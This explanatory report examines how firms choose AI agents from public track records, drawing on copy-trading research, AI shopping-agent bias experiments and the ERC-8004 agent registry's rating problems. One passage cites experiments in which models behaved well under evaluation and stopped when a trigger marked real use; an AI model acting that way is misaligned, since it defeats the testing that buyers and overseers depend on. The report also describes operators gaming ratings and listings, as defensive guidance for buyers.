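# Choosing AI agents by public track records that the agents can shape

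## Choosing an AI agent by its record, and why copy trading is a useful comparison

An AI agent is software that carries out tasks or makes decisions for someone else. The user is the person, firm or program that hands over the work, and the operator is the person or firm that runs the agent and earns from its use. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) uses Google's Deep Research to show how an agent differs from ordinary software. A search engine for academic papers finds papers, but the person searching has to do the reasoning. Deep Research takes an instruction in plain language, searches the web repeatedly, weighs the results and writes a report.

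People delegate to such software for much the same reasons that they hire human agents. Shahidi and colleagues name three: the agent's time costs less than the user's, the agent is better at the job, or the user wants to stay out of sight in a deal. Low cost also makes some jobs newly worth doing, like collecting dozens of quotes for a small repair. In exchange, the user gives up control over the individual steps and often can't see them, so the user needs some reason to expect good work. With an unfamiliar agent, that reason is often its track record, meaning the public information about its past results, such as scores, ratings, returns and completed jobs. But the operator, and sometimes the agent itself, can influence how the record looks.

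By late 2026, consumers face this choice as well as firms. Meta launched a personal agent called Muse in September, which Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) says "proactively helps people meet their goals". More than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up accounts within a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Fewer people use it regularly. A few weeks after the launch, a little over 3 million people gave Muse at least one prompt a week, according to The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*. Сизов (2026) reports in *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів* that Meta plans to keep Muse free for most people and take a percentage of the purchases they make through it. An operator paid this way earns more when its users buy more, whether or not the purchases are good.

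Someone who picks Muse is mostly trusting a company they already know. Track records matter more when there are many little-known sellers. Amazon Web Services (AWS) opened a category for AI agents and tools in its online marketplace in 2025. AWS expected 50 partner companies and got 900, and by July 2026 it had more than 3,400, each of which may offer several agents, according to an AWS vice president quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Enterprise agents drive AI growth in AWS Marketplace* (2026), part of a series that AWS sponsors. The crypto exchange OKX runs a marketplace where agents find jobs and earn digital currency. Each agent there has one lasting identity that builds a reputation across all its work, according to The Block's *OKX AI unveils marketplace for agents to find work and get paid* (2026). There are also open registries that anyone can join. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong,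 Li and colleagues, 2026) counted about 170,000 agents registered under a standard called ERC-8004, but most were empty placeholders.

Hygentra, a company that offers trading agents to retail investors, publishes the agents' results itself in *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (2026). The results cover 2,627 trades between February and August 2026. A single agent made 1,507 of them, so any figure for the whole group mostly describes that agent. A customer who uses such a figure is also relying on the seller's own records.

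### A firm with 200 agents to choose from

In an invented example, a firm wants an AI agent to handle its supplier invoices by reading each one, checking it against the order and preparing the payment. A marketplace lists 200 agents that offer to do this. It shows how many of each agent's jobs earlier users rated, and how many of those they rated a success. Agent A has 59 successes in 60 rated jobs, or 98.3%, and Agent B has 372 in 400, or 93%. A has the higher success rate, but its record is shorter, so one more failed job would lower its rate to 96.7%, while B's would fall only to 92.8%.

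Ratings are one of several things the firm could go on. Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026), in *Dissociative Identity*, list four kinds of evidence about an unfamiliar agent:

- a record of past transactions
- endorsements from other users or agents
- verification of the underlying model and its configuration
- certification by a recognised authority

The marketplace supplies only a summary of past transactions. The firm might also ask other companies what they use, look for proof that agent B runs on the model its operator advertises, or require an auditor's certificate. It could also produce its own evidence. Shahidi and colleagues expect users to rely on benchmarks (standard tests with published scores) and simulated tasks, and to send agents they already trust to interview new ones. They also expect people to worry, rightly, that operators will tune their agents to the benchmarks.

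### Adverse selection and moral hazard

Economists have names for the two main ways the firm's choice could go wrong. The first, adverse selection, arises because good and bad agents are hard to tell apart before the choice. Operators know far more about their agents than the firm does, and if the firm cannot see the difference, it has no reason to pay more for a careful agent. Careful agents presumably cost more to build and run, so their operators come under pressure to cut corners or leave the market, and the average quality on offer falls.

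Moral hazard arises after the choice, when an agent behaves differently because it already has the job. The firm cannot check every invoice, and it bears most of the cost of a missed error. The operator of agent A might have run an expensive model while the agent collected those 60 ratings, and might switch to a cheaper one once the contracts are signed.

A track record could help with both adverse selection and moral hazard, since Hu and colleagues describe reputation as both information and a sanction. It counters adverse selection by pooling what scattered users have seen, which helps the next user estimate what to expect. It also counters moral hazard, because an operator who lets quality slip can expect worse ratings and less business. Hu and colleagues think that both functions fail for agents built on language models. The parts behind an agent's name can change, so old ratings may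 describe components that are no longer in use, and a model with fixed weights does not learn from a bad rating the way a person does. They conclude that technical limits and live monitoring should replace reputation entirely.

That seems too strong for the invoice market. Agent B's operator loses income when the ratings fall, so the operator has a reason to fix the software even if the software is indifferent to them. Hu and colleagues accept that sanctions can still reach the identifiable operators of today's services. Their objection is stronger when one agent hires another, which hires a third, or when nobody can find an owner. But their point about changing parts applies to agents A and B as much as to any other agent.

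### How copy trading works

Agent marketplaces are too new to show how people choose over many years and how those choices turn out, but copy trading has a longer history. An investor (the follower) links an account to another trader's (the leader's), and the platform automatically repeats the leader's trades. *When Influence Misleads* (2025) uses data from eToro, one of the largest platforms. The data begin in August 2010 and include 87.5 million trades and 825,000 copying relationships by the end of 2013.

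IOSCO's *Online Imitative Trading Practices* (2025), a report from the international association of securities regulators, describes how copy trading usually works. The platform publishes a profile of each leader, which may include the leader's stated strategy, open and recently closed trades, profits and losses, number of followers, and rank on a public leaderboard of past results. The follower picks a leader, decides how much money to commit, and chooses whether to copy trades that are already open or only new ones. The platform then executes the leader's trades in the follower's account in real time, and the follower doesn't need to approve each trade or even know about it. The trades are often scaled in proportion to the money each person has committed. For example, if a follower commits $1,000 to a leader who trades with $10,000, a $500 purchase by the leader becomes a $50 purchase for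 the follower.

IOSCO found that some leaders earn nothing, while others receive a fixed sum from the platform, or a percentage of the money that follows them or of the volume traded. Crypto exchanges also use profit sharing, and IBTimes UK's *Futures Copy Trading Compared* (2026) compares the arrangements at five of them. If the leader's share is 10%, a follower who gains $200 pays the leader $20, but a follower who loses $200 bears the whole loss. The leader may lose money on the same trade, but only their own, so a leader with many followers and a small account has more to gain from a risky bet than to lose. Followers who trade with borrowed money can lose more than they put in.

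The follower also cannot easily seek redress from the leader. IOSCO found no contracts between leaders and followers, only between each of them and the platform. In *Copy Trading and the Rise of the Shadow Intermediary*, the law professor Sue Guan points out that anyone can become a leader without credentials. Because the money stays in the follower's linked account, leaders generally do not owe followers the duties that a money manager owes clients, even though they in effect decide how to invest the money.

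The two markets already overlap. Some of the regulators that IOSCO surveyed reported brokers whose "leaders" are AI systems or other programmed algorithms.

### Three questions about any public record

Persistence is the degree to which those who did well in one period do well in the next. A leaderboard can help a follower only if there is some persistence. Without it, the traders at the top were just lucky last time, and the follower has no reason to expect that luck to continue. Similarly, A's 98.3% is useful to the invoice firm only if it carries over to the firm's own invoices.

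Nobody reads 200 records with care, so users' choices depend heavily on the number that the platform displays most prominently. According to *When Influence Misleads*, eToro showed users each trader's average result on the trades closed in the previous 30 days. That window is short, and traders can keep a loss out of the average by leaving the losing position open. Publishing more data does not necessarily change what people look at. *The Limits of Behavioral Early Warning for Copy-Trading Blow-Ups* (2026) observes that followers on Hyperliquid, a crypto exchange that settles positions on a public blockchain, still see a headline return and a rank, but not the risks that the leader is taking from moment to moment.

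Leaders in copy trading describe their own strategies, and IOSCO warns that some promote returns they have falsified. Sellers in the AWS marketplace also write their own listings. The AWS vice president told SiliconANGLE that sellers want these listings to rank well in search engines, and AWS now gives them an AI assistant to help write them. Some of the readers are AI agents doing research for buyers.

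### Where the comparison holds and where it breaks

The follower's situation is like the invoice firm's in the ways that matter most for these questions. Both choose from a summary of work they did not watch. Both hand over authority in advance and bear most of the loss if the choice is bad, while the other side earns from being popular. What they chose may also change without notice. IOSCO lists unannounced switches of strategy among the risks to followers, and an operator can rewrite an agent's instructions without telling the firm.

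Trading results, however, are very noisy. Prices move for reasons that no trader controls, so a poor decision can make money and a sound one can lose it. Invoice jobs have clearer results, because an invoice either matches the order or it doesn't. Users may still rate a job wrongly, and some jobs are harder than others, but 60 rated invoice jobs are probably better evidence of an agent's skill than 60 trades are of a trader's. If success turns out not to last among traders, that would not show that agent B's 372 successes are worthless.

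Copying a trade can also make it less profitable for the follower. *Beyond Profit Rankings* (2026) describes this effect in prediction markets, where people trade shares that pay out if some event happens. Say 100 shares are on offer at 50 cents and another 100 at 52. The leader buys the first hundred. If no offers change, a follower who wants the same number a moment later has to pay 52. In a live market, sellers constantly change their offers, so the follower's price may differ. A small trial in October 2026 illustrates how hard the effect is to measure. Simulated copying gained about 44 units of a dollar-like token, while copying with real money lost about 3. But the 18 positions that both accounts opened and closed lost about 3.2 in each, so most of the gap came from trades that only the simulation completed, not from worse prices. Hiring an AI agent to process invoices has no similar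 effect, because Agent A doesn't become less accurate at reading bills when another firm hires it.

Unlike a follower, the firm can also test an agent on demand. A follower cannot test a leader on last year's market, because the leader already knows how it ended. The firm can give A and B the same old invoices and compare their results with its own staff's. But an agent may act differently under test. Hu and colleagues cite experiments in which models behaved well during evaluation and stopped doing so when they met a trigger that marked real use. A trial is therefore most useful when the agent cannot tell it from ordinary work.

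Software is also easy to copy. An operator can run thousands of instances of one agent at once, or list it under several names and drop any that collect bad ratings. Even honest listings may offer less variety than they seem to. Most of the agents in a 2025 index that Hu and colleagues cite rely on three families of models, GPT, Claude and Gemini. If that holds for the 200 invoice agents, many of them could fail on the same kind of invoice.

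An AI agent can also change overnight while keeping its name and ratings, because its operator can replace its model, instructions, memory or tools. A human leader who takes up a new strategy is still the same person, with the same habits and limits. If agent B's operator installed a new model last week, all 372 successes came from the old one. The new model may well be better, but the firm cannot learn that from the ratings.

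## Making a shortlist: how popularity and rankings steer the choice

The invoice firm cannot examine 200 agents closely, so it has to cut the list to perhaps eight before testing any. A good agent cut at this stage never gets tested. The firm knows very little about the agents at this point, but it can easily fall back on their order in the marketplace's list or their number of earlier customers. Research on traders, experimental volunteers and AI shopping agents suggests that such cues influence choices a good deal, often in ways that have little to do with quality.

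### What eToro's followers responded to

The largest body of field evidence comes from the trading platform eToro. In *When Influence Misleads*, Joseph, Riedl, Pentland and Moro analyse 164,634 people who traded on eToro between April and October 2013, mostly in foreign currencies. About 73% of them copied another trader at least once. Users could see each trader's 30-day average return and how many people were copying that trader.

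To find out which of these mattered more, the researchers took each occasion on which a follower started copying a leader, and paired it with another trader whom that follower was not copying. They then fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how each signal changes the odds that a trader is the one the follower picked:

log-odds of copying = follower effect + day effect + 15.68 × popularity + 0.34 × recent performance

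The researchers normalised both popularity and performance, so each coefficient is relative to the spread of its own signal. A few leaders on eToro had huge followings and most traders had hardly any, so one step on the popularity scale may be a jump that few traders ever make. The 46-fold difference between the coefficients therefore doesn't show that popularity counted 46 times as much as performance.

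The choice of comparison traders probably inflates the popularity coefficient too. A comparison trader picked from more than 100,000 will usually have few or no followers, and may never have appeared on any page the follower viewed. Part of the 15.68 coefficient may therefore reflect only that people copy traders they can find. A better test would compare the chosen leader with the others on the same screen. The regression also omits the messages that leaders posted on their profiles. Still, popularity was clearly associated with being copied, and recent performance added little.

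For the average trader, popularity and 30-day performance hardly moved together over time, with a correlation of 0.11. Following popular traders would do less harm if their popularity depended more on good results.

Traders who never copied anyone gained about 1 basis point (a hundredth of a percent) per trade on average, while those who did copy lost about 11. Weaker traders may be more likely to copy, but that alone would not explain why copiers lost more on their copied trades (about 61 basis points, or $6.10 on a $1,000 position) than on their own (about 7, or 70 cents). Copying may not explain the whole gap either, because the two kinds of trade may differ in other ways, such as how long people held them.

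An earlier analysis of eToro is more favorable to the crowd's judgment. *Popularity and Performance* (Krafft, Zheng and colleagues, 2014) followed 24,587 users over 100 days in late 2011 and found that good recent results attracted more new followers to traders who already had some. Users could sort traders by popularity, so this pattern might have arisen because popular traders were easier to find. The researchers therefore looked separately at traders with at most one follower and at traders outside the 100 most popular, whom visitors would reach only after a lot of scrolling. The pattern held in both groups, though the analysis left out days on which a trader lost followers.

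Krafft and colleagues suggest that taking popularity into account may be sensible. If each person copies a trader with a probability equal to their belief that the trader is good, the number of followers sums up what everyone has learned so far, and a new result should be weighed together with that number. This works only if the earlier results were evidence of skill, because if they were mostly luck, the follower count reflects that luck.

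### Does it help to weight performance more?

*When Influence Misleads* recommends that platforms steer people towards performance and away from popularity. It bases this on a simulation of a copy-trading platform, in which cutting the weight of popularity relative to performance by 10% improved overall results by 6.6%. But in the real eToro data, a trader's recent performance did not predict their later performance, so it is hard to see how choosing traders on that basis could help.

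A follower who picks a trader on a good run benefits from part of the rest of that run because of how the simulation generates returns. Each simulated trader's daily result combines the average return of that trader's leaders on the previous day with a result from independent trading. The independent part follows an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, a random series that drifts back towards its average after each shock. At the researchers' settings, it drifts back slowly enough that good days tend to follow one another. If a trader's independent result is 10 basis points above average today, tomorrow's is expected to be roughly 3.5 to 5 basis points above average, depending on how one computes the daily steps.

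The one-day delay also helps followers. The researchers added it to prevent loops in which two traders copy each other and inflate both their returns, but as the equations stand, someone who picks a leader after a good day can collect that day's return. A real follower can't, because the price has already moved.

The eToro traders showed no such runs. The researchers shuffled each trader's daily results into random order and recalculated the 30-day averages. The shuffled records looked as persistent as the real ones, so the apparent persistence came from the overlap between 30-day windows. Shuffling keeps each trader's overall average, so the test leaves open whether some traders are better than others in the long run. The simulation therefore shows that weighting performance helps in a market where good runs continue, but the study's own evidence indicates that they did not continue on eToro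 in 2013. The advice may suit the invoice firm better than the traders it was written for, since an agent that reads invoices accurately this month will probably do so next month if nobody changes it.

A similar doubt applies to the finding that people who changed leaders more often did better, by about 2 basis points for each unit on a logarithmic scale of how often they switched. The measure of success covers all of a person's trades, including those they didn't copy. Frequent switchers may be more attentive, or may have made fewer copied trades, the kind that lost most. This evidence is too weak to justify replacing an invoice agent every month.

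### Experiments on copying and delegating

Field data cannot show what followers would have done with different information, so economists have recreated the choice in experiments. In an early one, *Copy Trading* (Apesteguia, Oechssler and Weidenholzer, 2020), participants could copy any of 80 earlier investors with one click. *Motives for Delegating Financial Decisions* (Freer, Friedman and Weidenholzer, 2026) reports that 35% of those participants delegated and that copying could substantially increase the risks people took. Success was mostly luck, and the investors at the top of the earnings ranking had taken a lot of risk.

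A ranking by earnings almost automatically puts risk-takers at the top. Suppose that 40 of the 80 investors pick a gamble that pays 88 on heads and 6 on tails, and the other 40 pick one that pays 40 or 30. If each investor gets a separate coin toss, about 20 of the first group win 88 and take the top places. The other 20 or so get 6 and end up at the bottom, where few people look. A newcomer who copies someone from the top will therefore copy a risk-taker, whether or not they want the risk.

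Freer and colleagues studied why people delegate by giving 589 people in the UK a series of choices among gambles for real money. In the simplest task, one option paid 100 tokens on heads and nothing on tails, and the other paid the reverse. Expertise can't help with this choice, but between 44% and 55% of participants still paid to use an earlier participant's choice. The price was 10 pence or £1, depending on their group, and the share who paid varied with the price and with what they could see about the people they could choose from. In the hardest task, dividing money among six gambles, between 52% and 71% paid to delegate.

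The researchers think that many people delegate to avoid the decision, or to have someone to blame if it goes badly. They inferred this by ruling out other motives. To test whether people delegated to save effort, they ran a second experiment in which 200 people had to complete each task before deciding whether to delegate it. Delegation fell by only about 7 percentage points, a drop of borderline statistical significance. Some participants may also have delegated just because they could.

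The experiment also tested whom people choose. Participants saw a panel of five earlier participants. The quality rating measured how much money each one's choices had left on the table, and the earnings depended heavily on luck. The 2024 version of the paper, Freer, Friedman and Weidenholzer (2024), gives the panel:

| Panel member | Decision quality | Risk taken | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | Low | High | £8.50 |
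| C | Low | Medium | £4.60 |
| E | High | High | £3.50 |
| B | High | Medium | £2.90 |
| A | High | Low | £2.50 |

When the quality ratings were hidden, more than 90% of those who delegated chose C or D, the two high earners with poor judgement. When the earnings were hidden, more than 90% chose someone with a high quality rating. When both were visible, the choices split about evenly, although the instructions had warned that earnings were a very noisy guide. Seeing the earnings also seemed to make people less sensitive to the price of delegating. Raising the price from 10 pence to £1 cut delegation by 17 percentage points when earnings were hidden, but had little effect when they were visible.

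These results are better evidence of what people pay attention to than of how large the problem would be in a real market. Freer and colleagues picked the panel so that quality and earnings would conflict, but on a real leaderboard the two may partly agree. Participants copied one past decision by someone who did not know anyone would copy it, whereas a follower on eToro signs up to copy the future trades of a leader who knows about the audience. Participants also learned their results only at the end, so they could not find out sooner that they had chosen poorly. The researchers could calculate decision quality because they knew the odds of every gamble. A marketplace would have to estimate it, and operators would try to influence the estimate.

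### What gaining followers does to a leader

A large following can also change the trader who has it. *Social Audience Size as a Reference Point* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that a crypto trading platform ran on 12,000 active traders in the summer of 2023. Followers receive notifications of a trader's moves, and traders earn nothing from having followers. Every week for four weeks, the platform gave artificial followers to a randomly chosen majority of the traders. Within this group, traders who began with nine followers or fewer gained one a week, and the others gained nine a week.

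Over those four weeks, the traders who received no artificial followers returned 15.3% on average, while the traders who did lost 0.8%. Those with artificial followers opened about 34 positions, compared with 29.5 for the others. They also borrowed more relative to their own money, and a slightly smaller share of their trades made a profit. The harm was greatest in weeks after a profitable one. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign of overconfidence, since a trader who is making money can easily read new followers as proof of skill.

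The size of the effect is uncertain. Crypto returns are extremely uneven. The median trader in the experiment lost 43% in the same four weeks, so a few enormous gains must have pulled up the averages. Excluding extreme results and inactive traders shrinks the gap from about 16 percentage points to 8. The effect on returns was not significant among the most experienced tenth of traders.

For the next four weeks, the company took followers away from some of the boosted traders, but this did not undo the damage. Those who lost followers took more risk than boosted traders whose numbers the company now left alone, and their returns were about 12 points lower, or 3 points lower when extreme values are excluded. The researchers suggest that these traders had come to see the higher count as normal and gambled to win it back.

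A leader's record may date mostly from before the followers arrived, so someone who joins after a surge in popularity could be copying a bolder trader than the record shows. An invoice agent is unlikely to take more risks because it has gained customers, but rapid growth gives its operator another reason to switch to a cheaper model.

### When software makes the choice

The firm could have an AI assistant read all 200 listings and make the shortlist. Experiments with AI shopping agents suggest that this replaces human biases with different ones.

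Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, tested three models in a mock online shop that showed eight products in two rows of four. They shuffled the positions and randomly varied prices, ratings, review counts and badges to isolate the effect of each on the choice. All three models favoured the top row, but GPT-4.1 favoured the first column, Claude Sonnet 4 the middle two and Gemini 2.5 Flash the right-hand side. With Claude Sonnet 4, a product that won 4.5% of choices in the bottom right corner would win about five times as many in the middle of the top row.

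The table shows what happens to a product that an AI agent would otherwise pick 10% of the time.

| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Overall Pick" badge from the platform | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Average rating 0.1 higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |

Allouah and colleagues still found position effects when they replaced the web page with a plain text list, so the page's layout was not the cause. Telling the model to ignore position made little difference. When Google moved Gemini 2.5 Flash from a preview to its official release, the model switched from choosing the bottom row more often to choosing the top row more often. A seller could therefore lose customers when a model is updated, even if the product and the page stay the same.

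Ratings had even larger effects in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025). For 14 of the 17 models, a higher rating raised a product's chance of being chosen by 30 to 80 percentage points, far more than comparable effects in people. When the ratings were equal, the models chose by price, and one favoured the cheaper product by 93 points. They seemed to base each choice on one attribute instead of weighing several. An assistant like this might choose agent A over agent B because 98.3% is higher than 93%, and ignore that A has done 60 jobs and B has done 400.

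Popularity claims also influence AI models. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, showed models two equivalent products, added one sentence to the description of one of them, and raised its price until the model recommended it only half the time. The extra price measures what the sentence is worth to the seller. Across 113,472 trials with seven models, mostly older ones such as GPT-4o, several of the added sentences looked equally strong when prices were equal, each winning at least 95% of the choices, but the price increase needed to offset them ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%.

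Some of the sentences were claims like "chosen by over 10,000 customers", which a seller can make without proof. The researchers also tested Jev, a model that gives a probability for each choice instead of writing an answer. Most of the cues had little effect on it, but the strongest popularity claims still influenced it. A genuine bestseller may be a better product, so giving such a claim some weight isn't necessarily irrational, but the model can't check whether the claim is true.

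Newer models still have this problem. *CAVEAT* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on 20 shopping tasks in a store that could steer buyers in eight ways. The model made the best purchase every time with all eight switched off, and 51.7% of the time with all eight on. When the researchers switched them on one at a time, sponsored placement and preferential ranking did the most harm, while trust signals and scarcity messages did little. The model's main mistake was to stop searching too early, so it could choose a product it saw first before finding a better one. This is consistent with the penalty for a "Sponsored" label in the earlier experiment. The label makes a product slightly less attractive, but the placement that comes with it determines which products the model sees.

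Early stopping can get worse when an assistant hires a service, because offers arrive at different times. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), AI assistants requested proposals from simulated businesses, and the first to reply had a 10- to 30-fold advantage. Two of the models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, accepted the first proposal every time under some conditions. In such a market, an operator would gain more by making its agent reply faster than by improving the agent's work.

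De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, found that AI agents outside any laboratory chose which pages of a small public wiki to write on roughly in proportion to each page's share of the recent edits they could see. A page with a fifth of those edits got about a fifth of the choices. Among pages with similar numbers of earlier writers, a page with ten visible edits was about eight times as likely to be chosen as a page with one. Past popularity mattered much less. Having a few earlier writers made a page somewhat more likely to be chosen, but further writers, up to about fifty, made no difference.

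Picking a wiki page is quite different from buying a service, and these agents may have had little reason to compare pages on quality. If the rule carried over to marketplaces, though, an operator could gain customers just by listing the same agent several times. Someone who listed an invoice agent under five names, and got all five into the 20 results an assistant reads, could expect about a quarter of the choices.

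### Drawing up the shortlist

The firm can guard against much of this by fixing its criteria before it browses the marketplace. It might require that an agent work with its accounting software, read invoices in both of the languages its suppliers use, charge no more than 40 cents per invoice, and have a success rate of at least 90% over 50 or more rated jobs. Suppose 48 of the 200 agents qualify, including A and B. The minimum number of jobs is a mild popularity test that shuts out newcomers, so the firm should keep it low. With a 90% cutoff, A's 98.3% and B's 93% both pass, so the gap between them doesn't decide the choice before the firm knows how reliable either figure is.

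The firm should then hide popularity from whoever makes the choice. A colleague can copy the qualifying agents into a spreadsheet in random order, leaving out ranks, badges and customer numbers. This is probably more effective than resolving to ignore them. In the experiment by Freer and colleagues, about half of the delegators still chose the high earners after a warning that earnings were noisy, but fewer than 10% did when the earnings were removed. The number of rated jobs should also be hidden at this stage, because it mostly shows who was already popular. The firm should restore it later, when estimating how reliable each success rate is.

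Some candidates should come from below the top of the list. Suppose the marketplace ranks B among the first 20 of the 48 qualifying agents, and A much lower. The colleague could draw eight agents at random from those 20 and eight from the other 28, and the firm could then pick the best eight of the 16 against its criteria. A would have a 29% chance of being drawn (8 in 28), but no chance if the firm read only the first page. B might be left out, since its chance of being drawn is 40%. Drawing more agents would raise both chances but require more reading. The random draw also reduces what an operator gains from buying or gaming a high rank.

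None of the experiments tested these steps together. The case for using them with people rests on how strongly people's choices respond to what they are shown. The evidence for AI assistants is more direct. When Allouah and colleagues told the models to ignore position and prioritise price, the models gave more weight to price and less to the platform's badge, although some position bias remained. The firm should therefore give its assistant the written criteria, remove the badges and any popularity claims, and have the assistant read every listing before choosing.

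The firm can then check for position bias by running the assistant twice, the second time with the 16 agents in reverse order. An assistant that takes the first eight will return two lists with no agent in common, and one that picks at random will repeat about four. If it is applying the criteria, the two lists should be nearly the same. Averaging the two runs would hide the bias because, as Buecheler and colleagues point out, a model that always picks the first of two options appears to favor neither once the order has been balanced.

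## Checking whose record it is and who wrote the ratings

Agent A's 59 successes in 60 jobs are useful to the invoice firm only if the system that earned them will also read the firm's invoices, and if the people who rated it had hired it for real jobs. A marketplace usually keeps its reviews in a private database, so outsiders can rarely find out how often either condition fails. ERC-8004 is an exception, because anyone can inspect every rating.

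### A public register of agents

ERC-8004 is a draft standard for listing AI agents on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single company controls. Its first version (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed three registries. The identity registry gives each agent a number and links it to a file describing what the agent does and how to reach it. The reputation registry holds ratings. The validation registry would hold the results of independent checks, such as a second party redoing the job.

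The identity and reputation registries went live on the Ethereum blockchain on 29 January 2026. By September they ran on more than twenty blockchains, according to *What is ERC-8004?* (Singh, 2026), a guide from the infrastructure company Alchemy. The validation registry went back for rework and is not part of the official release. So the standard currently provides a shared place to record opinions about agents but not checks of their work.

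Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and rating on three blockchains (Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base) from launch until 13 May 2026. They found 173,473 registered agents, but only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid file declaring at least one live service. These shares may be too high, because they rely on what the files declare. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) contacted 910 web hosts from a separate catalogue of paid services for agents, and only 474 still answered with a request for payment.

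The number of registrations has grown since. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposal from May, reports about 200,000 agents on at least 23 blockchains. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports more than 550,000 by October, though the two counts may not cover the same registries. Neither count shows how many of these agents do any work.

### Is it still the same agent?

Under ERC-8004, an operator can change an agent's model or instructions and keep the old ratings. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that an identity should therefore tie together the operator, the service's address, the version of the model or software, the tasks it may perform and the evidence of its past behaviour. A buyer could then ignore any ratings from before the last change.

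A hash can reveal such changes. It is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a piece of text, and it changes if the text changes. In May 2026, Tiago Merlini Ferrão proposed in the forum thread *ERC-8004* that agents publish a log with a fingerprint for each significant action. The fingerprint would cover a description of the agent, including its model and the model's provider. If it no longer matched the one from registration, users would know that the description had changed.

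This would catch an operator who openly replaces one model with another, but the fingerprint doesn't cover the agent's instructions, so an operator could rewrite them without changing the fingerprint. A provider can also update a model and keep its name. The operator's own software writes the log, and Ferrão accepts that an agent could log the right fingerprints and still take actions it doesn't log. Some processors can prove which code they ran, which is stronger evidence, but Ferrão expects most ERC-8004 agents to lack that hardware.

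A cheaper option for the invoice firm is to ask each operator when it last changed the model, instructions or tools, and to require in the contract that the operator announce further changes. The firm can also run the same 100 old invoices with known answers through the agent every month. Results will vary a little by chance, but a large shift would suggest that the agent has changed, even if its operator says it hasn't.

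An identity can also change owners. In the first draft of ERC-8004, trading identities was only a possible future feature. In the released version, each identity is a token of the kind used for digital collectibles, so its owner can sell it along with its ratings. The buyer then has a clean history that somebody else earned. Singh advises users to check for changes of ownership, which the blockchain records.

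Most such changes may be innocent, though. Xiong and colleagues found that an account associated with a platform called Nookplot had received 6,975 new identities and passed 6,909 of them on to different accounts, which presumably belonged to its users. A transfer after an agent has collected its ratings deserves more suspicion than one on the day of registration. A seller can also avoid leaving a trace by handing over the password-like key to the account, or by selling the company that owns it, which is also possible on ordinary marketplaces. Nobody seems to have counted how many identities people have sold.

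It is just as hard to tell how many operators are behind a list of names. The 1% of accounts with the most agents own 58.5% of all agents on Ethereum, 54.9% on Base and only 12.1% on BNB Smart Chain. The low figure on BNB Smart Chain doesn't necessarily mean that it has many independent operators, because more than half of its 90,145 agents share one description, "AI-driven multi-chain trading agent with on-chain reputation". One operator may have opened a separate account for each of these agents, or many people may have used the same tool and left its standard text unchanged. The high figures on the other two blockchains don't necessarily mean few operators either, since platforms like Nookplot register agents on behalf of others.

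Eight names on the firm's shortlist could belong to just three operators, and agents from the same operator may all fail on the same invoices. A simple precaution is to ask for the legal name of the company behind each listing. This also helps expose an operator who drops a name after failures and starts again under another.

One agent can also have several records. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* describes its author's own agent, which runs on three blockchains and has a separate, unlinked identity and score on each. Xiong and colleagues compared 159 agents that had ratings on both BNB Smart Chain and Base. Nearly all scored between 90 and 100 on BNB Smart Chain, but their scores on Base ranged from 40 to 100, and the correlation between the two scores was 0.05. An operator could show customers whichever score looks better.

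### Did the reviewers hire the agent?

The rules on who may rate an agent have changed since the first draft, in which De Rossi and colleagues had the agent authorise each client to rate it when it accepted the client's task. A later draft on Ethereum's standards site kept this rule and limited scores to between 0 and 100. The rule gave operators some control over their reviews, since they could authorise accounts of their own and might withhold permission from a customer they expected to complain. The released version drops the rule and lets anyone except an agent's owner and authorised managers rate the agent, including unhappy customers and people who have never used it. They can enter almost any number.

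Many ratings have little to do with a customer's experience. QuickNode (2026), which runs a website for browsing the registries, lists a score of 100 for an agent on Ethereum with the comment "Audited implementations of ERC-8004 lead to higher confidence in deployments." The comment praises the standard rather than any job the agent did. Another QuickNode page shows that a different agent, on Base, had received the same score and comment a day earlier. Other ratings are technical checks. Common labels in *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) include "liveness" and "reachability", so a high score may mean only that a server answered. Reviewers can withdraw a rating, but nobody in that dataset had done so.

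To judge whether an average of such ratings could guide a choice, Xiong and colleagues set four conditions:

- **Commensurability:** all the ratings in the average measure the same thing on the same scale.
- **Robustness:** a few dishonest ratings cannot move the score as far as their author wants.
- **Groundedness:** each rating reflects a real interaction between reviewer and agent that others can verify.
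- **Economic soundness:** manipulating the score costs more than it can earn.

They conclude that the registry currently meets none of them. Reviewers use different scales even under the same label. Of the 19 Ethereum ratings labelled "review", half were 4 or lower and a quarter were 86 or higher, apparently because some reviewers scored out of 5 and others out of 100. If one customer gives an agent 5 out of 5 and another gives it 60 out of 100, the plain average is 32.5, which matches neither opinion. On Base, reviewers used the rating field 732 times to post an agent's revenue.

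The registry accepts almost any number as a rating and summarizes ratings with a plain average, so one extreme rating could take the most-rated agent from 99.9 to zero, despite its 1,552 ratings. A cap at 100 would prevent this, but a few more ratings can still matter because rated agents on the three blockchains average only two to seven each. Looking only at labels that seem to use a 0–100 scale, Xiong and colleagues calculate that one more top rating would bring the median agent to 90, and that five or fewer would do so for 68% to 88% of agents, depending on the blockchain.

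On a capped scale, a longer record is harder to distort with false ratings. Raising agent B from 93% to 98% would take 1,000 false successes, while an agent with the same success rate and a tenth as many ratings would need only 100. Damaging a good agent's record is much easier, since 14 false failures would put B below 90%. The firm should therefore be wary of unsupported bad ratings as well as good ones.

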